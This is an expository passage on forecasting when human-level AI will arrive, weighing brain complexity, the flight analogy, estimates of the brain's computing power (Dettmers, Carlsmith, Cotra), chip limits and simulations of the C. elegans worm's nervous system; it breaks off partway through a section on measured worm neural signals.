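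The tightrope walker example is a rough test of Allen and Greaves's pessimism about this route. In 2011 a reader in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* guessed that human-level AI would probably not be far off once an AI could make the tightrope inference. Language models now make such inferences routinely, but GPT-4 scored only 27% overall on the AGI scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, despite full marks for common sense. The inference was therefore easier than Allen and Greaves implied, and a weaker sign of general intelligence than the reader supposed.

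Within neuroscience, the brake seems to have worked much as Allen described. Xconomy's *Paul Allen's Big Bet* (2012) reports that Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, expected brain research to resemble cosmology, where each discovery shows scientists how much more there is to explore. In an Allen Institute article, Saskia de Vries, a neuroscientist there, describes a more specific bottleneck. Researchers had moved from recording single cells to hundreds or thousands at once, but their analytical methods lagged behind, and they might need more advanced mathematics to make sense of the data.

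AI developers did not have to wait for this work. They could test a network's performance and keep the changes that improved it, without explaining why those changes helped. The same happened with protein folding. In 2010 Myers called predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence an unsolved but essential step towards simulating a brain from genetic data. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It learned from shapes that biologists had determined over decades of experiments, and it did not provide a theory of how a protein folds. Myers's actual prediction was that no computer would derive all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence by 2020, and it was correct.

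AlphaFold also suggests where slow science can still hold AI back. A network can do without a theory, but it needs examples, and for proteins these came from the kind of patient laboratory work that Allen and Greaves described. Language models had plenty of human writing to learn from. For an ability that leaves no such record, developers may have to wait for someone to collect the data or understand the mechanism. Long-term memory could be such an ability, although the complexity brake argument doesn't show that it is.

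Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that building can be easier than understanding because the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, inscrutable. One source of this intuition is an experiment that Adrian Thompson published in 1996. Thompson used a chip whose circuits a computer could rearrange, and searched for a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. A program tried random arrangements, kept the best ones, and mixed and altered them over thousands of generations. The winning circuit worked well with only 37 of the 100 available cells. Five of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit failed when Thompson switched any of them off. The evolved circuit apparently relied on physical quirks of that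 particular chip.

Thompson could not fully explain the circuit, but he had written the program that produced it. Byrnes thinks brains are similar. An adult brain contains a lifetime of learned detail that perhaps nobody will ever untangle, but the algorithm that does the learning may be simple enough for people to work out and write down. This fits the genome limit, which applies to what the brain starts with and not to what it later learns.

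Allen and Greaves could accept the division and still find some support in Byrnes's view. According to the discussion below his post, human intelligence needs a great many of the cortex's repeating columns of cells, suitable initial connections between regions, and signals from older parts of the brain, such as those that mark human speech as worth attending to. Somebody would have to learn enough about these to imitate them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible path to AGI. If he is right and language models fall short, the date of AGI depends on brain science, but only on the part that deals with learning.

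### Engines and bird muscle

Allen and Greaves used birds to show how hard it is to copy a living thing. Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from them, because people built flying machines without copying birds very closely. He imagines two parallel conversations, one about AGI and one about flight in the late 1800s. The AGI sceptic objects that artificial networks leave out glial cells, the chemistry inside neurons and the brain's ability to grow new cells. The flight sceptic objects that flying machines leave out the movement of air between feathers and a bird's ability to grow new ones. The flight sceptic was right about birds, but aeroplanes needed neither feature.

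On Kokotajlo's account, aeroplanes did need an engine that was powerful enough for its weight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power and weight of historical engines, mainly from before 1910. The ratio of power to weight rose over the decades and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights. Kokotajlo had earlier heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented persistently. He concluded from a graph of the data that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on progress in engines.

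The data are rough, and Kokotajlo lists several of the problems. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines. For much of the steam data, only the weight of the whole locomotive was available, which makes the engine look weaker than it was. The value for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo judged that none of this would change the overall picture, and he is probably correct, since he needs only the right decade or so.

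Other evidence from the history of flight makes the engine look less decisive. In 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed around 200 pounds. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed around 180 pounds, so Langley's was nearly four times as powerful for its weight. His aircraft still fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, so a good engine was not sufficient. Kokotajlo could reply that with two teams so close together, somebody would have succeeded within a few years anyway.

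A later flight is stronger evidence against a threshold at the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo notes that human muscle delivers about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, even in fit people at their peak. In 1977, a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Condor*, a very light aircraft with enormous wings, around a course more than a mile long, because better design and materials had made up for the lack of power.

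There is also no physical reason for the threshold to be exact parity with birds. If an engineer enlarges a flying machine without changing its shape, its weight grows with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the square. Each square metre of wing then carries more weight, so the machine must fly faster to stay up. The power it needs per kilogram rises in proportion to its speed, and so to the sixth root of its weight. The Wright Flyer with its pilot weighed about a thousand times as much as a pigeon, so a pigeon enlarged to that weight would need roughly three times as much power per kilogram. The Wrights avoided most of this increase by using wings that were very large for the weight they carried.

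Power and ingenuity can therefore substitute for each other. Kokotajlo stresses that power can replace ingenuity, arguing that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown with very simple designs. He imagined, for example, a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity, but later conceded that the low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable. The mistake doesn't refute him, since he never claimed that more power makes every design workable, but it shows that even a crude flying machine needs someone to understand stability. For forecasts of AGI, it matters just as much that ingenuity can replace power. Good enough methods might produce AGI with less computing power than a brain has, and poor ones might require far more.

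### Why evolution makes complicated things

The more general part of Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on engines. He thinks that even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for AI that transforms the economy, the human brain would look just as complex as it does now. He gives five reasons.

Evolved creatures are usually hard for people to understand, even when a simple machine can match their abilities. Observers in the 1800s watched buzzards glide without flapping and had little idea that rising air was holding the birds up. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder, so evolution favours tricks that make a small brain more capable. A longer childhood would provide more experience but also more chances to be eaten, which favours inborn instincts over learning. Evolution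 can find these refinements with almost no extra testing, since it already tests millions of individuals in every generation. An animal with a highly capable brain but no instincts might not reproduce. Much of a brain's complexity may therefore serve to give the animal the right goals without adding to its intelligence.

Research on birds since then fits the claim about understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* (2022) reports the discovery of major factors in birds' agility more than a century after the first aeroplanes. The complexity also sometimes matters less than it seems to. Aerospace engineers once imagined an aircraft modelled on a pigeon, with a pilot controlling every feather. According to Gizmodo Australia, researchers later found that they could model the wing with two variables, the angle of the whole wing and the angle of a finger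 joint. An elastic tendon moves the feathers together.

Kokotajlo's reasoning can be stated in terms of probability. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose someone begins with even odds on whether AGI requires brain-like complexity. If it does, brains are certain to be complex. If it does not, evolution would still very probably have made them complex, say with 90% probability. Observing that brains are complex then raises the probability that AGI requires such complexity from 50% to only about 53%. The 90% figure is an assumption, but the five reasons make it hard to argue for a much lower one.

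However, the reason about brain size creates a problem for Kokotajlo. If evolution's tricks let a small brain do the work of a large one, a machine without those tricks may have to be much larger than a brain, or train for much longer. Complexity could then delay AGI until computers were another ten or a hundred times more powerful, though it would not make AGI impossible. The length of the delay would depend on how fast developers can add computing power.

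He also explains why developers might soon find a missing property even if AGI does need it. They can search for it automatically, as evolution did but more efficiently. Larger networks and longer training make the search easier because more designs will work. People can also think of solutions or borrow them from biology. These are reasons for optimism, though they don't predict when AGI will arrive, and they mean that a sceptic cannot establish delay just from how long evolution took.

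### How typical flight is

Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence. He would like to see a thorough survey of attempts to build things with obvious counterparts in nature, and says that if flight proved typical, that would be strong evidence for short timelines. He chose power-to-weight ratio as the key variable before looking at any figures, so he did not pick it to fit the graph. But he already knew that aeroplanes exist and roughly when they appeared, so he was choosing an example that had succeeded.

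People learned to make ammonia for fertiliser, as they learned to build aeroplanes, without needing to understand how living things do it. Some bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch made ammonia from nitrogen with an iron catalyst, great heat and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and a factory was producing it by 1913. Chemists worked out the structure of nitrogenase only in the 1990s and still argue about how it works.

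Attempts to replace blood have gone worse. Red blood cells carry oxygen on a protein called haemoglobin, so engineers tried giving patients purified haemoglobin without the cells. But outside the cell, haemoglobin removes a chemical that keeps blood vessels relaxed, and trials found more heart attacks and deaths among the patients who received it. The cell was a detail engineers had hoped to leave out, but it turned out to be necessary, and after decades of work hospitals still depend on donors.

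Artificial organs give mixed results. Since the 1940s, dialysis machines have done part of the kidney's work by passing blood along a thin membrane, through which waste drains away. No machine can replace a liver for long. The liver makes blood proteins, breaks down drugs, stores sugar and performs many other chemical tasks, and a patient whose liver fails completely usually needs a transplant. These cases are as hand-picked as flight, so counting them would prove little, but they suggest that brute force works best when a job depends on one or two quantities, such as lift or the removal of waste, and works badly when the job consists of many separate tasks that each need their own mechanism.

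General intelligence has some features of each kind. Much the same training methods produce models that translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which suggests that a few quantities account for a lot. But GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory and much better in other areas, which suggests that at least some abilities need their own invention. Flight may also be the easier problem. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence appeared once. Everyone could also see whether an aeroplane had left the ground, while experts still disagree about what would count as AGI.

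For the comparison to yield a date, intelligence must also have an equivalent of the power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo proposes the size of a network and the length of its training, which he compares with the size of a human brain and the length of a human lifetime. In 2021 he estimated that the largest network was about a thousandth the size of the brain. He acknowledges that he gave no argument for choosing these two variables and left both vague on purpose. An engineer could test bird muscle on a bench and compare it with an engine in the same units, but a similar comparison for the brain requires an estimate of how much computing it does.

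## How much computing the brain does

The amount of computing a brain does is measured by how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work, since a brain does not do arithmetic the way a computer does. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that a computer performs in a second. Estimates for the human brain run from about 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The highest is a hundred million times the lowest, which is enough to move a forecast of AGI by decades.

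Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making neural networks more efficient, argued for the highest figure, at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs. Deep Learning*. Tianhe-2, the Chinese supercomputer that then led the main world ranking, reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test designed to resemble practical work. Computers would have to double in speed 21 times to reach 10²¹. Dettmers calculated that this would happen in 2037 if speeds doubled about once a year, in 2053 if each doubling took 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it took three. He leaned towards 2078 because the links between chips, which hold back large neural networks, were improving slowly. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

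This quantifies the delay condition, which Allen and Greaves never did. The necessity condition depends on the assumption that AGI needs about as much computing as a model of the brain's signalling.

### The sum behind the highest estimate

Older estimates, including Kurzweil's, multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (connections) on each and by how often neurons fire. Dettmers thought this left out the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can produce small electrical spikes, which don't always make the whole cell fire. He therefore treated each neuron as a small neural network and multiplied six factors to get his estimate.

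| Factor | Value | Running product | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 86 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | Well established |
| Updates per second | 200 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | Far above the average firing rate |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | Several times too high |
| Moments considered for each synapse | 5 | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ | Probably unnecessary |
| Dendritic branches per neuron | 250 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | Doubtful as a count and as a multiplier |
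| Moments considered for each branch | 5 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Probably unnecessary |

Some of these values conflict with others in the same post. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the brain would have 860 trillion, but the usual figure is about 100 trillion and Dettmers gives 10 trillion elsewhere in the post. He also counts 300 billion dendrites in an adult brain, or three to four per neuron, while his formula uses 50 per neuron, with five branches each. He seems to have taken values for a large neuron and applied them to all 86 billion, though he says 50 billion of those are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

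Dettmers took the five moments from visual perception. People need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he settled on five. But each frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, while his formula repeats the calculation 200 times a second. Repeating it 30 times a second, to match the frames, would make the result about seven times lower. The figure of 200 is also not a typical firing rate. Some neurons fire that fast in bursts, but the average across the brain is probably about one spike a second or lower, because every spike uses energy.

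Steven Byrnes, who argued that building an intelligent machine can be easier than understanding the brain, examined the formula in 2021 and objected mainly to multiplying synapses by branches. This pairs every synapse with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one. A program could first add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that takes about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million.

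Byrnes also pointed out that a program does not have to look back at five earlier moments if it stores a running total for each part of the neuron and updates it. It can also skip most synapses at any given step, since most have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds. Together these changes lower the estimate about 50,000-fold, to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes asked readers not to quote this number as his own estimate, because he was only showing that the formula does not support 10²¹.

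Dettmers expected corrections to raise his estimate, because he had left out glial cells, signalling between proteins inside the neuron, changes in which genes a neuron uses, and much else. But many of these processes are slow. If a neuron changes which genes it uses over minutes or hours, a program can simulate that change at the same pace, and a calculation that runs once a minute adds very little to one that runs 200 times a second unless each run is enormous. The faster processes, such as electrical activity within the dendrites, are a more serious omission.

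### A network that imitates one neuron

Research since 2015 has supported Dettmers's view that single neurons are complicated. The most cited result comes from a 2021 paper by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reprinted in Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron.

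"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron rather than recordings of a living cell. The simulated cell was a pyramidal neuron, a large cell with many branching dendrites, from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. The researchers fed it random patterns of incoming signals for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict, from the same signals, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

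The researchers first tried a much simpler model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. For the detailed neuron, the first network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given a millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it did not, this network rated firing as more likely in the first about 99% of the time. Other networks with five to eight layers did about as well.

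Most of the depth came from the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. It lets current through only if a chemical signal arrives while the nearby membrane is already electrically excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. The researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation and adjusted the rate of incoming signals so that the cell fired as often as before. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then imitated this cell equally well, using only 43 milliseconds of input. The single-unit network still failed, so other features of the cell also add some complexity.

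ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University brain research centre where the three worked, puts the number of artificial neurons needed to simulate one cortical neuron at 600 to 900. Measuring the computation in FLOP/s gives Dettmers more support. By a rough count, the seven-layer network needs on the order of ten million operations for each millisecond it predicts, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives nearly 10²¹ FLOP/s, the figure Dettmers reached by a different method.

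But the multiplication again treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. It also assumes that no smaller network would have worked, although the researchers were not trying to minimise operations. The task would also be easier if less precision were required. *Dendrites and Efficiency* contrasts the result with Poirazi and Mel's 2003 finding that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. Nobody knows how much of the millisecond detail matters to thought, and ELSC leaves it to future research to determine which of these capabilities the brain uses.

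Human neurons may take more computing to simulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that in simulations, an upper-layer human cortical neuron could support about 25 independent NMDA spikes, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat cell. That might raise the estimate by a small multiple, which matters little when the range covers eight powers of ten.

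Simple Heart cites dendrites as an example of a crucial mechanism that nothing in modern AI mimics. The 2021 experiment is good evidence that dendrites do a lot of processing, but it also weakens the claim that machines need them. Several hundred artificial units without dendrites reproduced what the whole dendritic tree did, and the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the biological simulation it copied.

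### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
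- The functional method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method sets a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics.
- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain.

He gave most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs one to 100 operations to handle each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Unlike Dettmers's formula, this estimate counts no operations for a synapse when no signal is crossing it.

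The functional method was less reliable, because neuroscientists are unsure what the visual cortex computes and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Carlsmith took estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range was not far too low. Estimates from some neural network models of the retina were higher, but he gave them even less weight.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, 10²¹ FLOP/s would use about a seventh of the brain's power even at perfect efficiency, and cells are probably far less efficient than that. Carlsmith did not consider the method airtight. One difficulty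 is that simulating a process may take many more operations than the number of bits the process erases. For example, simulating water swirling in a glass in detail takes a great deal of computation.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was already within this range at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith warned that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

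He also warned that the experts who spoke to him may have leaned towards low estimates, and that there was no consensus in neuroscience. Some researchers start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence before leaving anything out. Experiments cannot easily settle the disagreement, because neuroscientists do not know what tasks most circuits perform and so cannot tell which details those tasks require.

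### Simulating neurons and running their algorithm

Most of these methods estimate how much computing would be enough. To support a later date for AGI, Dettmers needs to show that less would not be enough. The amount of computing needed to simulate a brain does not establish this, because a machine might do the same work with less.

Byrnes replies that the computing needed to simulate neurons is a poor guide to the computing needed to run the algorithm they carry out. Animals produce rhythms with tangled circuits of neurons that have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. The full physics of a transistor is also very complicated, but only a small part of that detail affects the computation.

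Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple because people can learn rocket engineering, although their ancestors did nothing like it except in the most general sense. He reasons that an algorithm that can learn such a new subject must rely on broad assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. Byrnes presents this as an intuition. It is better evidence about how hard the algorithm would be to write than about how hard it would be to run, since a short program can take an enormous amount of computing.

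In 2021 he considered it an open question whether brain-like algorithms would need a lot of computing power by the standards of large data centres. In December 2025 he added a note saying he no longer stood by many details of the reply's opening section, part of which discusses how much computing brain-inspired vision programs need. He said he was more confident than ever in the rest, including his criticism of the formula.

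Dettmers had anticipated the claim that better algorithms could manage with less computing and called it "rather arrogant", because nobody knows how the brain learns. He argued that brains need so much energy that evolution must have optimised them thoroughly. This is a reasonable argument that brains use energy well, but not that they use the fewest possible arithmetic operations. Evolution had to work with cells, and a process that takes a cell little energy may take a computer many operations to reproduce. Dettmers also accepted that engineers need not copy every detail of the brain. He asked which details they could leave out but had no answer, and his minimum depends on which details those are.

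A contributor to the forum thread *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* suggests that the analysis is much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour. AGI doesn't depend on whole brain emulation and can take shortcuts that emulation can't.

### A lifetime of computing

A computer as fast as a brain would still have to learn. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but needed 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The nearest human equivalent of training is growing up. Lifetime compute is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the seconds a person takes to reach adult competence, usually rounded to 10⁹, or about 32 years:

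- At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, lifetime compute is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.
- At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it is 10²¹ × 10⁹ = 10³⁰ FLOP.

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated total of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for an AI system. Developers rarely disclose the figure, so later models may have used more. The Grok 4 estimate is 500 times the lower lifetime figure, a two-thousandth of the higher one, and five times the figure for the top of Carlsmith's range, 10²⁶ FLOP.

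The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM. If the lower figure is right, a shortage of computing no longer explains the absence of AGI. But that much computing was not enough with the methods developers had. GPT-4's training used an estimated 20 times the lower figure, and the model scored 27% on the AGI scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. The brain may have a better learning algorithm, or it may begin life with abilities that a new network has to acquire. In either case, a sceptic could still say that something is missing, but it would be a method or a set of innate abilities, and the size of the brain would not show how long developers will take to find it.

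If the higher figure is right, developers need 2,000 times as much computing. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade. At that rate, developers would close the gap in about five years. The rate probably can't last, because if a run the size of Grok 4's costs $500 million, one 2,000 times as large would cost $1 trillion at the same prices. Cheaper chips would lower that cost, but closing the gap would take longer if spending slowed. Dettmers's estimate for the brain therefore implies a delay of years or decades, depending on money and chips, but does not clearly imply a delay of a century.

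### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used calculations like these to forecast when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She started from several biological reference points, or anchors, and adjusted for falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra adjusted upwards because early machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor addresses the objection that a baby inherits the results of evolution. It expresses Brooks's point about evolutionary time as an amount of computing, by adding up the computing done by every nervous system since neurons first appeared. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny worms whose nervous systems each performed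 about 10⁴ FLOP/s, then a billion years of evolution comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates for training a network about as powerful as a brain with current methods. These estimates centred on values from about 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

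The lifetime anchor may be too low because a child's brain starts with useful wiring and instincts. The evolution anchor is probably far too high as a requirement, since natural selection was not directed at intelligence and most of the worms included in the estimate contributed nothing to it. An engineer, by contrast, can reward the desired ability directly. The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is wide enough to support almost any forecast, so the dates depend mainly on how much weight each anchor is given.

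Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach of forecasting AGI from the brain's computing in 2021. He argued that machines will use computing so differently from brains that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to theirs. Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict, wrongly, machines of human ability by about 2010. Yudkowsky's objection undermines forecasts that AGI must be near because computers have caught up with the brain, and equally Dettmers's claim that it must be far off because they have not.

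Other critics tested the method on abilities that machines already have. They argued that Cotra's middle estimates, applied to vision, would have required far more computing than developers actually used. They attributed much of the overestimate to "horizon length", a multiplier for how long a system must act before it gets feedback. Language models get feedback on every word, so it is unclear why the multiplier should be large for them. A defender of the method replied that the framework is sound and that different inputs give a date in the 2020s. That may be true, but a method that can give either the 2020s or the second half of the century doesn't support either date by itself.

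### Twenty watts and the limits of chips

The brain uses about 20 watts, while the supercomputer Tianhe-2 drew 24 million watts. The brain's efficiency per operation depends on how many operations it performs per second. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. The brain is about 25 times as efficient as this chip if it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and about 25 million times as efficient if it performs the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

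The brain's computing rate matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, under which a system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one B200 chip costs ten cents an hour, so the brain's low energy use would be no obstacle if one chip could do a person's work. If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, matching it would take about half a million chips and $50,000 of electricity an hour, which would exceed the limit for any ordinary job.

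The largest AI companies now buy enough chips to reach 10²¹ FLOP/s on paper, more than a decade before the earliest date Dettmers gave. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him because he used a test that demands high precision and a lot of communication between processors. But neural networks tolerate low precision, and chip designers used this to improve AI hardware much faster than he expected.

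Training a large AI model also takes a lot of energy. Training Grok 4 probably took several hundred million kilowatt-hours, tens of thousands of times the 5,600 or so that a brain uses in 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). But a company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, while every human has to learn separately.

By 2021 Dettmers had taken the harder position that classical computers could never reach AGI. He expected physical limits, such as the speed of light and the difficulty of removing heat, to stop progress within a couple of years, after perhaps another hundredfold improvement. One reply was that such limits restrict how good a chip can be but not how cheaply factories can make it. Companies can also connect more chips, though this takes increasing amounts of power and communication.

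In a December 2025 essay, Dettmers relied less on estimates of the brain. He argued that computing is a physical process, and that moving data to where a chip uses it takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic but do little to reduce those needed to move data. He thought that graphics processors had stopped improving much for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from measures such as lower precision, which designers can use only once. Meanwhile, each further step in AI performance takes a much larger increase in resources. He therefore expected scaling to run out within a few years. He also counted physical work as part of AGI, and thought that data for robots would be too expensive to collect.

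The argument about data movement is well founded, and chip designers already spend much of their effort on the problem. But even if chips stopped improving, better algorithms could keep reducing the computing a given ability requires. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that for language models this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Dettmers disagreed with this kind of optimism, arguing that current network designs are already close to the best the hardware allows. If he is right, and AGI needs thousands of times more computing than today's systems, physical limits could delay it for a long time. If AGI needs only ten times more, the improvements he still expected would be enough.

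## Simulating the brain of a worm, a fly and a mouse

Even a computer as fast as a brain cannot simulate one unless its programmers know what it should compute. The usual test case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of its nervous system in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that does everything the worm does. Big Think concludes that if we can't simulate 302 neurons and 5,000 synapses, we have little hope of simulating the 100 billion neurons of a human brain. A sceptic about AGI can go further and argue that people who cannot reproduce a worm's mind are nowhere near building a human one.

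### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The 1986 map was the first connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The biologist John White and his colleagues photographed very thin slices of worm through an electron microscope, then traced each neuron from one print to the next with coloured pens. This took 15 years, according to the survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells. It also had 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

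The map combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 analysis, describes a major gap in the data on neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

Later maps are more complete, but even a perfect map of this kind omits much of what a simulation needs. The number and size of the synapses give only a rough idea of how strongly one neuron affects another. The map often doesn't show how quickly the effect occurs, or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. For example, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, AFD, that has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but in practice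 excites it, because of signals carried by neuropeptides.

Neuropeptides are molecules built like short proteins that can drift to neurons with no direct connection to the neuron that releases them. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to 40 or 50% of their synaptic connections.

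### Simulated worms

Modellers have had to fill these gaps with estimates. In the mid-2000s, a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to find values for each neuron that made a simulated worm react to a poke as a real one does. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* points out that this approach was not entirely grounded in biology, and that several later attempts had the same problem. Many different sets of values could produce the right reaction, so producing it did not show that the team's values were correct.

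OpenWorm, the best-known project, grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. The project began the following year. Its volunteers model the worm at several levels, from the ion channels that let current into a cell to the muscles that bend the body. Researchers have recorded from only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm infers the properties of others from related channels in different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back. In that version, the worm cannot yet follow a smell to food, find a comfortable temperature or learn.

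BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback, so what the simulated worm senses affects how it moves. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and can zigzag towards the source of a chemical. The researchers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. They then used a computer to search for synapse properties that would reproduce recorded brain activity, so this model also relies partly on fitting. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* considers BAAIWorm's inability to learn the worst omission. The essay also lists worm projects going back to about 1997 and jokes that every five years someone expects a full simulation within the next decade.

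Another method predicts neural activity from past recordings, without modeling the biological mechanism. In 2024 a team led by Quilee Simeon trained neural networks to do this with recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues give an estimate that extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Measured signals and the wiring diagram

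Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring explains what the neurons do. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, held still under a microscope, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

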